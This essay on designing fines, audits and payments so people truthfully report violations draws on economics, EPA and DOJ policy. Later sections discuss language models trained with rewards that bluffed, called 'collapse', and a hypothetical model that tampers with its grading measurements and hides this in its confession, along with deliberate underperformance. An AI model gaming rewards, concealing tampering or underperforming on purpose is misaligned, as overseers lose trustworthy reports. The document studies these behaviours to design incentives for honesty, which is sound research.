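As a rule of thumb, the discount, as a percentage of the full fine, must exceed the offender's chance of escaping the fine. The guilty contractor escapes 84% of the time, so she needs a discount of more than 84%. Kaplow and Shavell observed that real discounts were often modest even when offenders who kept quiet were far from certain to be punished, and thought larger discounts would lead more offenders to report themselves.

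The comparisons so far are between two schemes with the same audit rate. When each audit does more good, a regulator may want to change the rate, and Kaplow and Shavell show that the best rate can go up or down. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, applied that model to industries with a few large firms. They found that self-reporting always leaves society better off, but compliance may rise or fall, depending on how many firms compete and whether larger firms cost more to audit. A regulator who could also choose the number of firms would accept more pollution in return for more competition and lower prices.

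The fine for a violation can also be too high. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, asked why so many firms meet pollution standards when the expected penalties are low. They assumed that firms must report on themselves and that the regulator can enforce the standard. Under plausible conditions, lower fines for breaking the standard lead more firms to meet it, because a firm that expects a small fine is more willing to admit a violation, and the regulator can then make the firm clean up.

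### Weak evidence and the standard of proof

The reduced fine separates the guilty from the innocent only because they face different chances of being fined after an audit. Suppose that an arbitrator decides after each audit whether the evidence justifies the $1,000 fine. A stricter arbitrator convicts fewer guilty people and fewer innocent people. If the client still audits 20% of denials, the workable range might change as follows.

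| Evidence and standard of proof | Guilty convicted after an audit | Innocent convicted after an audit | Workable reduced fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence, strict standard | 60% | 2% | $4 to $120 |
| Good evidence, middling standard | 80% | 10% | $20 to $160 |
| Good evidence, loose standard | 90% | 30% | $60 to $180 |
| Poor evidence, middling standard | 30% | 20% | $40 to $60 |

The width of the range is also the most deterrence the client can get, because it equals the difference between what guilty and innocent contractors expect to pay if they deny wrongdoing. In this example, the middling standard gives the widest range. A strict standard protects the innocent better, but it would require a larger discount for guilty contractors. Poor evidence makes the range very narrow. If audits convicted the guilty and the innocent equally often, no reduced fine would lead only the guilty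 to admit. Heiko Gerlach's *Self-Reporting, Investigation, and Evidentiary Standards* (2013) analyses the standard of proof and self-reporting together, since changing one alters what the other can achieve.

Offenders also differ in how well they hide violations. Suppose an audit finds the violation 80% of the time if the contractor left the log as it was, but only 30% of the time if she edited it to hide the violation. A contractor who left the log alone admits if the reduced fine is below $160, while one who edited it admits only if the fine is below $60. If the client charges $100, only those who left the log alone admit. Kaplow and Shavell list this difference among the reasons some people don't confess. They also note that some offenders underestimate the risk, and some firms don't know that a chemical they use is on the regulator's list.

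A client who raises only the full fine to get more admissions can make innocent contractors admit too. When the full fine is $1,000, an innocent contractor who denies wrongdoing loses $20 on average, so she would not pay a reduced fine of $160 for admitting. If the client raises the full fine to $10,000, a guilty contractor expects to lose $1,600 by denying and an innocent one expects to lose $200, so every innocent contractor is also better off admitting and paying the $160.

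He could avoid this by also cutting the audit rate to 2%, which brings the range back to between $20 and $160. Gary Becker made the general argument for large fines and few audits in 1968, and Kaplow and Shavell's basic model leads to the same conclusion. But an innocent contractor then has a small chance of losing $10,000 through someone else's mistake. Kaplow and Shavell accept that smaller fines may be better when audits are sometimes wrong and people dislike risk.

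Innocent people do admit to things they haven't done. In *The Innocent Defendant's Dilemma*, Lucian Dervan and Vanessa Edkins (2013) had 76 American students each solve logic problems alongside another student who was secretly working for the researchers. With some students, this partner asked for help on questions they were supposed to answer alone. The researchers then accused every student of cheating, whether or not they had helped. A student could admit it and lose the payment for taking part, or go before an academic review board. If the board found against her, she would lose the payment, her adviser would be told, and she would have to take an ethics course. The researchers told the students that the board convicted 80% to 90% of the people who came before it.

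Of the students who had cheated, 89% took the deal, and so did 56% of those who hadn't. In the model's terms, the threatened hearing was certain to take place, and students were given a single conviction rate that didn't distinguish the innocent from the guilty. Anyone who believed that figure had good reason to take the deal. Perhaps the surprising result is that 44% of the innocent refused, which suggests that many people would accept some loss to avoid a false confession. A payer can't count on this, however, and should check that an innocent person who cares only about money would still deny wrongdoing.

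### Random audits and a payer who keeps his word

Contractors must not know in advance whose jobs the client will audit. If he always audited the same fifth of contractors, the guilty ones in that group would admit because they would expect to lose $800 by denying. The other guilty contractors would expect to lose nothing by denying, so they would never admit. The average audit rate would still be 20%, but only a fifth of the guilty would admit.

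The client also has to carry out audits that he would rather skip. When the reduced fine is just below $160, all 100 guilty contractors admit, and the 900 who deny are telling the truth. He spends $72,000 on 180 audits, which lead to 18 convictions. As Kaplow and Shavell point out, everyone convicted this way is innocent. The client and the wrongly convicted contractors would be better off if he cancelled the audits after reading the forms. But if contractors expect him to do that, the guilty ones will stop admitting.

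The income from fines wouldn't give him a reason to audit either. If all 100 guilty contractors denied, auditing a random job would cost him $400 and bring in $170 on average, more than half of it from wrongful convictions. He therefore needs to commit himself to the audits before the forms come in. He could write the audit rate into the contract, prepay an outside firm to do the audits, or have someone else draw the jobs by lot.

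Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, studied how a payer should choose the audit rates he commits to. They considered people who make false claims, such as understating their savings to qualify for a benefit, and nobody in their setting confesses. But a contractor who falsely denies wrongdoing is in the same position, because she gets better terms if the client doesn't audit her and a penalty if he does.

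Kaplow and Shavell assume that people tell the truth if honesty and lying cost them the same. Das and colleagues assume that people then do whatever is worst for the payer. In one example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, an audit costs 1, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If the payer audits a quarter of the higher claims, a false claim gains an applicant 1 but costs her an average of 1 in penalties. The payer ends up with about 1.9 per applicant if everyone is honest, but only 0.25 if everyone entitled to 1 claims 2. He should therefore audit slightly more than a quarter of the higher claims. There is no exact best rate, because he can always save some money by moving a little closer to a quarter. For the same reason, the client should set the reduced fine a few dollars below $160.

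A fixed number of audits creates a subtler problem, because each denial is less likely to be audited when more contractors deny. Suppose the client has paid for 180 audits and sets the reduced fine at $155. If the guilty contractors admit, he spreads the audits over 900 denials, and a false denial costs $160 on average. If they all deny, he spreads them over 1,000, the audit rate falls from 20% to 18%, and a false denial costs only $144, which is less than the fine for admitting. Each guilty contractor therefore does best by doing what he expects the others to do, so the scheme can fail just because the guilty expect one another to lie. Das and colleagues show that the budget must be large enough to deter lying even if everybody made the most profitable claim. Here the client must budget for 194 audits, although he will carry out fewer if the scheme works.

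Das and colleagues prove that a client who pays for each audit separately gains nothing by reading the forms before he chooses the audit rates, provided that larger claims don't carry disproportionately large penalties. He can therefore announce the rates in advance and stick to them. He also doesn't need to know beforehand how many contractors are guilty. Only a limited set of audit policies is worth considering, and the set is the same however many are guilty, so he can try them over many rounds and lose less and less compared with the best one.

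They also prove that a larger penalty never harms the payer, because he can reduce the number of audits in proportion. But in their model an audit never punishes anyone who told the truth, so the result does not account for the harm large fines can do to innocent people.

### Evidence from firms

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested part of the theory by comparing facilities that had disclosed violations under the EPA's offer of reduced penalties with other facilities. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken some other enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both findings fit the model, in which people admit more when they think an audit is more likely or when the penalty for admitting is smaller.

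Their second study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that after firms disclosed violations, regulators moved their attention away from them, and the firms improved both their compliance and their environmental record. Neither study was a randomized experiment, so the firms that chose to disclose may have been the ones already improving. Firms also chose which violations to disclose, and may have picked only minor ones. Rablen and Samuel quote Toffel and Short's judgement that the link between self-reporting and better compliance is unclear in the wider literature.

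Laboratory experiments can test deterrence more directly. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and colleagues had participants play firms that could form cartels to fix prices. Fewer cartels formed when a firm could get leniency for reporting its cartel, but those that did form were more stable. When firms could earn a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level. A cartel member must fear its partners' confessions as well as an audit, so a discount for confessing can deter a group when it wouldn't deter someone acting alone.

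The best field evidence on paying for accurate reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, although the auditors there reported on other people's conduct. Industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment they ran with the state's regulator on 473 plants.

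A random subset of the plants came under a new system in which the regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution in response, by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with plants under the old system.

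The new system paid auditors for accuracy, added random checks, and removed the auditors' stake in pleasing the plant. These changes were mostly introduced together, so it is hard to say how much the payment achieved. The auditors were also reporting the plants' pollution, not their own wrongdoing. Plants that measured their own pollution would still have had a stake in the result, and the accuracy payment would have had to outweigh it.

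### The US Justice Department's terms in 2026

Prosecutors in the United States now offer companies a discount with published terms. *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, describes three levels. Companies that disclose, cooperate and put things right aren't prosecuted, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Companies that report in good faith but narrowly fail to qualify, or that have aggravating circumstances, normally get an agreement not to prosecute, without an outside monitor, and a fine 50% to 75% below the low end of the recommended range. Prosecutors decide the outcome in all other cases. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Or OIG?*, companies that don't disclose can get at most 50% off, and those that aren't prosecuted must still give up their gains or compensate victims where this applies.

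Suppose a company made $4 million from a fraud, and the recommended fine starts at $10 million. If it discloses and qualifies, it pays back the $4 million. If it keeps quiet and prosecutors find out, it pays back the $4 million plus a fine of at least $5 million, even if it cooperates fully. On these figures, disclosing is worthwhile only if the company thinks its chance of being caught is above about 44%. A prosecution also brings legal bills and lost contracts. If these come to $11 million, the break-even chance falls to 20%. The policy therefore works best on companies that have a lot to lose from a prosecution besides the fine.

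Kaplow and Shavell's scheme keeps deterrence the same by basing the reduced fine on the chance of detection. The Justice Department's policy instead bases the payment on what the company gained. A company that discloses gives up its profit but pays no criminal fine, so the prospect of disclosing later does little to deter it from breaking the law. Much of the deterrence has to come from punishing the people responsible, and the Department lists swift pursuit of guilty individuals as one of the policy's purposes.

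Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports an early case in which the German technology company escaped prosecution after cooperating and agreeing to pay $36 million over exports to Huawei. In July 2026, prosecutors declined to charge Campus Eye, which managed an optometry business, and it gave up $1 million. Mondaq's *First Health Care Declination* recounts that they indicted its founder the same day, accusing him of billing for unnecessary eye tests and paying kickbacks to doctors. A private equity firm that owned most of the company had removed him as a manager in 2024. A founder who is still in charge has a strong reason to block a disclosure that protects the company but exposes him to prosecution.

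Companies often have to decide whether to report before they know if anyone broke the law. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, the 2025 model for the new rules, encourages them to report potential wrongdoing even before they finish investigating. The main penalty for a company that reports is giving up its gains, and a company that turns out to be innocent has none to give up. But it still has to pay for lawyers and for cooperating with prosecutors. Suppose this costs $500,000, and the company thinks prosecutors have a 60% chance of discovering any fraud without its help. Let p be the chance, in the company's view, that there was fraud. In the example without the extra $11 million, the expected cost of disclosing is $500,000 plus $4 million × p, and the expected cost of keeping quiet is $5.4 million × p. The company will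 report only if p is above about 36%.

To qualify for the full discount under the 2025 definition, a company must report misconduct before the Department knows about it and before there is an imminent threat that the Department will find out. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's advice to offer more while the evidence is weak. If an employee complains both to the company and to the Department, the company can still qualify by reporting as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after the internal complaint. The Department also pays some whistleblowers. They make detection more likely, so a guilty company will accept a larger penalty in exchange for admitting what it did.

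The policy's weakest part is commitment. Steptoe's *Recalibrating the Disclosure Decision* warns companies that the benefits are available only at the Department's discretion. In the example, a company that sees a 70% chance of qualifying fully and a 30% chance of getting only the smallest near-miss discount expects to pay $5.5 million if it discloses. It will disclose only if it thinks the chance of being found out is above 61%, compared with 44% if it were certain to qualify. Under the 2025 policy, which gave near misses a fixed 75% discount, that threshold would have been 53%.

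Prosecutors must now try to tell companies as soon as practicable whether they qualify, but this helps a company only after it has come forward. Past cases give little guidance on how quickly a company must disclose. Gaskin (2026), in *What Enforcement Record Says About Timely Disclosure*, examined nine cases in which companies received credit for timely disclosure, and only two gave a measurable period. In October 2026, the Justice and Health Departments launched a pilot self-disclosure program for health companies that have overcharged the government or otherwise broken the False Claims Act. Appel (2026), in *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations*, reports that companies that disclose may pay less than half of what they would normally owe. By the rule of thumb above, a 60% discount would attract only companies that see at least a 40% chance of being found out.

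## Making empty and evasive reports pay less than specific admissions

The fines and discounts in the last section work only if the client audits some of the people who deny everything. He may not have the resources for that, because checking a denial means repeating all ten tests, which still misses violations he didn't think to test for. A specific admission takes much less work to check. He can get accurate reports without checking any denials, but he has to check the admissions and choose the two payments carefully.

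### What a denial should earn when nobody checks it

Suppose the client pays b for a denial, which he doesn't check, v for a specific admission that the judge accepts, and nothing for an admission that the judge rejects. The judge accepts 70% of true admissions and 10% of false ones. Some true admissions are rejected because the guilty contractor can't find the right log page or explains it badly.

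Suppose a client pays b for a denial and v for an accepted admission. A guilty contractor expects 0.7 × v if she admits and b if she denies, so she admits if 0.7 × v is more than b. An innocent contractor expects 0.1 × v from a false admission, so she denies if 0.1 × v is less than b. Both report truthfully if v is between about 1.43 and 10 times b. A client who pays $20 for a denial therefore has to pay between about $29 and $200 for an accepted admission.

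If an unsure contractor believes she is guilty with probability p, her chance of acceptance is 0.1 + 0.6 × p, which lies between the two rates. She admits when v times this chance exceeds $20.

| Pay for an accepted admission | What a true admission is worth | What a false admission is worth | Who admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $17.50 | $2.50 | Nobody |
| $30 | $21 | $3 | Anyone above 94% |
| $50 | $35 | $5 | Anyone above 50% |
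| $100 | $70 | $10 | Anyone above 17% |
| $250 | $175 | $25 | Everyone |

The contractor with a 30% doubt about test seven admits it once v exceeds about $71. The client can therefore set v according to how much doubt he wants to hear about, much as he could with the reduced fine.

The upper limit on v is seven times the lower one because the judge accepts true admissions seven times as often as false ones. As with audits, the range vanishes if the judge can't tell the two apart.

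The client has to pay something for a denial. If b were zero, an innocent contractor would gain by inventing a violation, because she would have a 10% chance of receiving v and nothing to lose. Embarrassment about admitting a violation has the same effect as a larger b. If everyone would give up $40 to avoid admitting one, whether or not the admission is true, the client has to set v as though a denial paid $60, which means between about $86 and $600.

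This scheme always pays guilty people more than innocent ones. An innocent contractor gets only b. A guilty contractor can also collect b by denying, so she admits only if she expects more than that. At v = $50, a contractor gains $15 by skipping a test on purpose and admitting it. As before, the client can cancel this gain with a deduction for skipped tests, which is $60 if he repeats the tests on one job in four.

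Barak and colleagues make a similar comparison for a judge who checks both admissions and denials and pays the same for either if it seems true. If a false denial fools the judge half the time, a guilty reporter earns more on average by admitting, as long as the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time.

### A test with language models

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ran the closest test of this condition. They trained small language models to say whether a Python function was correct. Half of the functions were correct, and each of the others had one small change that broke it. A model earned b for answering "correct", and nobody checked that answer. If it answered "buggy", it also had to supply an input on which the function failed. A program ran that input through both the function and a correct version, and the model earned a larger payment only if the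 results differed.

A model that calls a broken function "correct" is always paid, like a guilty contractor who reports "nothing to declare". Calling the function "buggy" and giving an input that proves it corresponds to a specific admission, so the larger payment is v. The guilty contractor's acceptance rate corresponds to the share of a model's attempted proofs that the checker accepts.

The researchers used two other tasks. In one, a model read a list of facts and rules and said whether a given statement followed from them. It earned b for saying the statement followed, even without a valid proof. To earn v for saying it didn't, the model had to list every statement that did. The other task was school mathematics, where "I don't know" earned the guaranteed payment and a correct answer earned more. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

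The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and raises the probability of those that earned more than the group's average. In a group that contains both bluffs and honest attempts, each bluff earns b and each honest attempt earns, on average, v times the acceptance rate. Training should therefore favour honesty when v times the acceptance rate is greater than b, which is the same condition as for the guilty contractor.

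Bottman and Oblomkov tried seven combinations of model and task, with acceptance rates between 66% and 86% before this training. They counted a model as collapsed if it ended up giving the honest answer on at most 20% of the questions where it could have bluffed. No model trained with a ratio above 1 collapsed. In six combinations, they found both a ratio at which models collapsed and a higher one at which they stayed honest. In four of these six, 1 lay between the two ratios. In the other two, models stayed honest at ratios slightly below 1 (0.94 and 0.95).

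Models can stay honest at a ratio below 1 because practice improves their proofs. The researchers showed this by comparing the real checker with a lottery that paid for honest answers at random, as often as the checker would have paid the untrained model, so a better proof earned nothing extra. On the logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the real checker first became much less honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest answers. Their acceptance rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which pushed the ratio above 1. All four models trained with the lottery collapsed. Across nine matched pairs of runs at ratios below 1, five checker runs ended honest and two ended in between, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

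If a client tried to save money by accepting 70% of admissions at random, guilty contractors would expect the same payment as before, but they would have no reason to keep the log page that proves what they did. Innocent contractors would expect just as much from a false admission.

At ratios slightly above 1, the models became less honest before they recovered. Training also included correct functions, and learning to call those "correct" made the models say the same about broken ones. At a ratio of 1.25, both code models almost stopped reporting bugs, and they were still recovering when training ended. When the researchers trained one of them only on broken functions, it reported 92% of bugs after ten steps, compared with 26% when correct functions were included. But by step 30 it was calling every correct function buggy.

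Rewarding "buggy" too highly on broken functions also made the models say it about correct ones. This happened even though the checker never accepted a false claim of a bug. In the contractor's case, v has an upper limit because the judge accepts some false admissions, so the same reasoning would put no limit on v here. From measurements taken before training, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the effect on correct functions would dominate at a ratio of about 2.2.

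| Ratio of v × acceptance rate to b | First model: correct functions called correct | Second model: correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 74% |
| 2 | 79% | 78% |
| 3 | 45% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the two models found 93% and 87% of the bugs but called about half of the correct functions buggy, even though false alarms earned them nothing. If the same ceiling applied to a reporter with a 70% acceptance rate, v could be only about three times b, instead of ten times. But the ceiling varies with the task. For one of the logic-puzzle models, the researchers estimated it at about 4, higher than any ratio they tried.

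They recommend starting with a high v and lowering it once the acceptance rate has risen. On the harder logic puzzles, they first trained a model with rewards only for valid proofs, which raised its acceptance rate from 66% to 77%. They then set v at 1.39 times b. In three runs, this model ended with 78% to 82% honest answers, compared with 20% to 47% for a model trained at the lower v from the start.

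The collapsed models could still tell the answers apart. The researchers had built a simple classifier that used one model's internal activity before training to distinguish the two kinds of puzzle, and it could still distinguish them in ten collapsed models.

But these models were judging programs and puzzles, not their own conduct. They had done nothing wrong, so they had only b to lose by being honest. The code results also come from a single run at each ratio. The experiment is good evidence that a model will bluff if an unchecked answer earns more than an honest attempt, but it doesn't show whether a model would admit its own misconduct under the same payoffs.

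### When silence counts against people

So far b has been a fixed sum. A payer can also judge people by what they don't show. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why this can force everyone to disclose what they know, an argument now called unraveling.

Suppose the client pays $500 for each test he believes the contractor ran. Contractors are equally likely to have run six, seven, eight, nine or ten tests. Each has a log that proves how many she ran, and she can withhold it but can't forge it. If nobody showed a log, the client would assume an average of eight tests and pay each contractor $4,000. Contractors who ran nine or ten would therefore show their logs. The average among the rest would be seven, so those who ran eight would show theirs too, and then so would those who ran seven. The client can therefore assume that anyone who shows no log ran only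 six.

In 1985, Ronald Dye showed that this argument fails if some people really have no evidence to show. Suppose a fifth of contractors lost their logs through no fault of their own, and the client can't tell who they are. A contractor who ran six or seven tests can withhold her log and pass as someone who lost it. The silent contractors ran about 7.1 tests on average, so the client pays each of them about $3,540, which is $540 too much for someone who ran six and about $1,460 too little for someone who ran all ten and lost the log. If half the logs were lost, the client would pay each silent contractor about $3,790.

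This problem is extreme for a form that asks for violations, because most contractors have none to admit. If the client treated every empty form as a sign of guilt, he would punish honest work and encourage false admissions.

The client can use the unraveling argument only if he asks for something that every innocent person can provide. For example, the contract could require a time-stamped photograph of the gauge after each test, with a copy sent to the client's server at once. A contractor who ran test seven would then have a photograph of it, so one who reports "nothing to declare" without a photograph would stand out. A few cameras will still break, and each failure makes a guilty contractor's excuse slightly more believable, so the client should make copies easy and failures rare.

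*When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) studies how often a payer should ask for such evidence. Its example is the American waiting list for liver transplants, where sicker patients have priority. Transplant centres must submit new test results every week for the sickest patients and as rarely as once a year for others, but they can also submit results in between. Centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority and delay reporting those that lower it.

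In their model, the authority can't distinguish a centre with no new result from one hiding a bad result unless it has asked for a test. If testing costs the centre nothing, the authority has to ignore any result sent in a period when it didn't ask for one. Otherwise the centre would test anyway and report only the favourable results. They find that the authority should often ask for more evidence after a report that favours what the centre wants. By the same reasoning, the client should ask for the photographs from contractors who have declared nothing as well as those who admit a problem.

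### The small admission that hides a large one

Instead of leaving the form empty, a guilty contractor can admit a lesser offense. Suppose she skipped test seven and also filed some paperwork late. The client pays $50 for any accepted admission. The judge accepts a true admission of late paperwork 95% of the time, because the date stamps prove it, but accepts one of a skipped test only 70% of the time. If she can name only one, she earns more by naming the paperwork, which pays $47.50 on average, than the skipped test, which pays $35. If the form has room for both but she would be ashamed to mention the test, she can admit only the paperwork and still feel that she has confessed.

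*I cheated, but only a little* (Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi, 2014) reports experiments on people who admit to only part of what they did. Partial confessions were common, especially among people who had cheated as much as they could. People chose them because they correctly expected others to find a partial confession more believable than a denial. That makes a partial confession more useful to someone hiding something. People who partially confessed also felt worse afterwards than those who confessed everything or nothing, which they had not expected. This regret doesn't help a payer, because it comes after the payer has read the form.

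Firms also tend to disclose their smaller violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that firms disclosed under the EPA's offer of reduced penalties with those the agency found through its usual enforcement between 1994 and 1999. Of the about 3,400 disclosed violations, 91.5% were failures to report or keep records, compared with 17.0% of the violations the agency found itself. Many of the agency's own cases involved pollution, such as discharging waste into water without a permit.

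One company, GTE, accounted for 511 of the 600 violations that the EPA highlighted in a 1998 newsletter. It had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 telecommunications sites.

A missing report can be more serious than a slow leak, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared fines. The average fine was $5,674 for disclosed violations, before any discount, compared with $17,800 for violations handled in the agency's own proceedings and $527,236 for those that went to court. Disclosed violations also had lower average fines than those in the agency's own proceedings under each law they compared except the Clean Air Act, which had only four fines for disclosed violations.

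Pfaff and Sanchirico raise the possibility that firms were admitting small violations to distract the agency from large ones, but they had no data to test this, and they suggest several other explanations. Record-keeping failures may be cheaper for a firm to find. Private citizens can also sue over some violations, and disclosing illegal emissions probably puts a firm at greater risk of a lawsuit than disclosing a missing form.

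The discount may also favour minor violations. The EPA waives only the punitive part of a fine and still collects what the firm saved by breaking the rule. Under the rule of thumb for discounts, a firm discloses if the waived share of its fine exceeds its chance of escaping, regardless of the fine's size.

GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, and the agency waived $2.38 million of its fine. Disclosing was therefore worthwhile if GTE thought it had more than about a 2% chance of being caught. A factory that saved a lot of money by not treating its waste might have only half its fine waived, so it would disclose only if it thought the chance was more than 50%. So an offer that looks the same for everyone can attract mostly trivial admissions, even if nobody is trying to distract the agency.

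To test whether firms disclose minor violations to distract inspectors, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the EPA announce, in some areas, that disclosures won't affect a firm's chance of inspection. If firms there then disclosed fewer minor violations, some of the earlier disclosures were probably meant to keep inspectors away. The mix of disclosures may have changed since the 1990s, because the EPA now takes them through an online portal and automatically processes those about civil violations.

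### When the judge may not understand the admission

Serious violations can be harder to explain than trivial ones. A commenter on Barak and colleagues' post about confessions on the forum LessWrong raised this objection to OpenAI's scheme. Suppose a model has tampered with the measurements used to grade its work, in a way that is hard to describe. If it omits the tampering and lists a few small faults, the judge might have a 0.1% chance of noticing. If it explains the tampering in full, the judge might have a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession as inaccurate. The model then does better by omitting the tampering.

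If a bad mark costs $100 in either case, concealing the tampering costs 10 cents on average and explaining it costs $5, which is 50 times as much, even though the judge is right 95% of the time when the model is honest.

The commenter's remedy is a bonus for the most serious thing that the model accurately admits. Let B be the bonus, which the model gets if the judge understands the explanation, and L the cost of a bad mark. Explaining pays better than concealing if

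0.95 × B − 0.05 × L > −0.001 × L,

so B has to be more than 0.049 × L / 0.95, or about 5.2% of L. When a bad mark costs $100, a bonus of $5.16 is enough. If the small faults would earn a bonus of $2 anyway, the serious admission needs about $7.26.

The bonus has to grow quickly as the violation becomes harder to explain.

| Chance that the judge understands | Bonus needed if a bad mark costs $100 |
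|---|---|
| 95% | $5 |
| 80% | $25 |
| 50% | $100 |
| 20% | $400 |
| 5% | $1,898 |

The commenter thought that a bonus would probably work for anything the judge had more than a 20% chance of understanding. That should cover most blatant cheating, but perhaps not a model that deliberately underperforms on a task where good work is hard to define. At 20%, the bonus has to be four times the loss from a bad mark. A bonus this large would encourage invented confessions unless the judge very rarely believed them.

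One of the researchers replied that they were exploring ways to give the judge more computing power than the model it assesses, and were imposing a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. If the judge detected only 0.1% of omissions, the penalty would have to be $5,000 to make concealment cost $5 on average. A better judge would help more. If it detected 5% of omissions, a $100 penalty would be enough, and if it also misunderstood fewer explanations, the penalty could be smaller still.

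### Getting the serious violation onto the form

The client can ask specific questions, pay for each item, pay more for serious admissions, or penalize omissions. All four can produce better reports, but each gives the reporter a different way to earn money without telling the client what he wants to know.

The easiest change is to ask specific questions. If the form asks about each of the ten tests in turn, the contractor can't answer "nothing to declare", and an admission about late paperwork doesn't answer the question about test seven. She has to admit skipping it or tell a specific lie, which the client can expose by repeating one test instead of ten. OpenAI's confessions use a similar format, in which the model lists the objectives a good answer should have met, whether it met each one, and any uncertainties and conflicts. But people answer only what the client asks. Barak and colleagues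 acknowledge that a model might answer their questions honestly and still not mention a problem they hadn't thought to ask about. A contractor who used a borrowed gauge can truthfully say that she ran all ten tests. The form should therefore end with an open question about anything else the client would want to know.

If the client pays for each item the contractor admits in reply to the open question, he gets longer lists, but some of the items may be false. Suppose an accepted item pays $25 and a denial pays $20. Once the contractor has admitted one thing, she has already given up the $20, so she loses nothing by adding false items. Each false item has a 10% chance of acceptance, so it earns her $2.50 on average, and twenty earn her $50. Charging $3 for each rejected item removes that gain, and it costs a contractor who truthfully admits a skipped test only 90 cents on average.

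Even with the charge, she can still list true but trivial faults or split one fault into many, and somebody has to read them all. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare this to a prosecutor having less time for serious crimes because she must respond to every confession. The client can avoid this problem by paying only for the most serious accurate item on the list.

That payment has to depend on how serious the item is. Suppose an accepted admission of late paperwork pays $25, so it is worth $23.75 to someone who filed late. A contractor who also skipped a test has a 70% chance of having that admission accepted, so she will admit the test if it pays more than about $34. Someone who only filed late might exaggerate and say she skipped a test, but with a 10% chance of acceptance, she gains from this only if the admission pays more than $237.50. The client can choose any amount between the two, but a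 contractor who filed late and thinks there is a 30% chance that she skipped test seven will report the test only if it pays at least $85. At $60 she would mention only the paperwork.

He should publish the scale of seriousness in advance. Otherwise contractors will exaggerate ordinary mistakes, and he will be tempted to call everything minor when he has to pay. Paying more for reports of serious violations also makes those violations more profitable to commit, so the deduction for a skipped test has to rise with the payment.

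Penalties for omission avoid that last problem because they don't pay anyone for having done wrong. But they also punish people who forgot something or didn't know about it, and judges sometimes see omissions that aren't there. If the judge wrongly found an omission in 2% of complete reports, a $5,000 penalty would cost an honest contractor $100 on average, five times what she earns for a truthful denial. She would refuse to fill in the form, or protect herself by listing everything anyone might later call a violation, and the client would be back to reading long lists.

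For a form like the contractor's, the best starting point is to ask about each test, pay once for the most serious accurate admission, and charge a small amount for claims the judge rejects. Heavy penalties for omission make sense only when the judge often catches omissions and rarely flags ones that didn't happen. Before setting any of these amounts, the client should try the form on jobs where he already knows what happened, to learn how often his judge accepts true admissions and how often it accepts false ones.

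## Paying for truthful answers that nobody can check

So far the client has always had something to check, such as a repeated test, an inspector's finding or a log page. But some conduct leaves no evidence. No inspector will ever find out whether someone in a drug trial drank alcohol at home, and nobody can tell years later why a psychologist left a result out of a paper. The client can still compare one person's answer with other people's. If honest answers are correlated, a payment can depend on that correlation even though nobody ever learns x.

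### Using one answer to predict another

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, worked out such a payment for product reviews and called it the peer-prediction method. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product pleases 85% of customers and a poor one pleases 45%. A customer who dislikes it lowers her estimate that it is good from 50% to 21.4%, so she puts the chance that the next customer will like it at

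0.214 × 85% + 0.786 × 45% = 54%.

The payer turns her answer into a forecast of the next customer's answer and pays her for the forecast's accuracy under a proper scoring rule. "I disliked it" becomes a 54% chance that the next customer will say they liked the product, and "I liked it" becomes 71%. She believes the chance is 54%, so the truth earns her a better score on average, −0.69 under the logarithmic rule compared with −0.75 for the lie. She doesn't have to do this arithmetic, as long as she trusts the payer to do it correctly. If the payer instead rewarded her for agreeing with the next customer, she would say she liked the product, because the next customer probably will.

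The client could use the same method by asking the electrician who was on site that week whether he saw the contractor running test seven. From past jobs, the client knows that electricians say yes 90% of the time if the test took place, and 30% of the time if it didn't, because they mix up the days. He treats the contractor's denial as a 90% forecast that the electrician will say yes, and her admission as a 30% forecast, and pays her under the $100 quadratic rule.

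| What happened | Expected pay for denying | Expected pay for admitting |
|---|---|---|
| She ran test seven | $91 | $55 |
| She skipped it | $43 | $79 |

She earns $36 more on average by answering honestly, whether or not she skipped the test. She can also report a probability. If she reports a 30% chance that she skipped the test, the client converts this into a forecast of 72%, which matches her own expectation if she believes what she reported. If she believes the probability is p but reports q, she loses 36 × (p − q)² dollars on average, compared with 100 × (p − q)² when the client learns the truth. The 100 falls to 36 because it is multiplied by the square of the gap between 90% and 30%, so a weak witness gives her little incentive to be honest. If the electrician's answers differed by only 10 percentage points between the two cases, a flat lie would cost her $1 on average.

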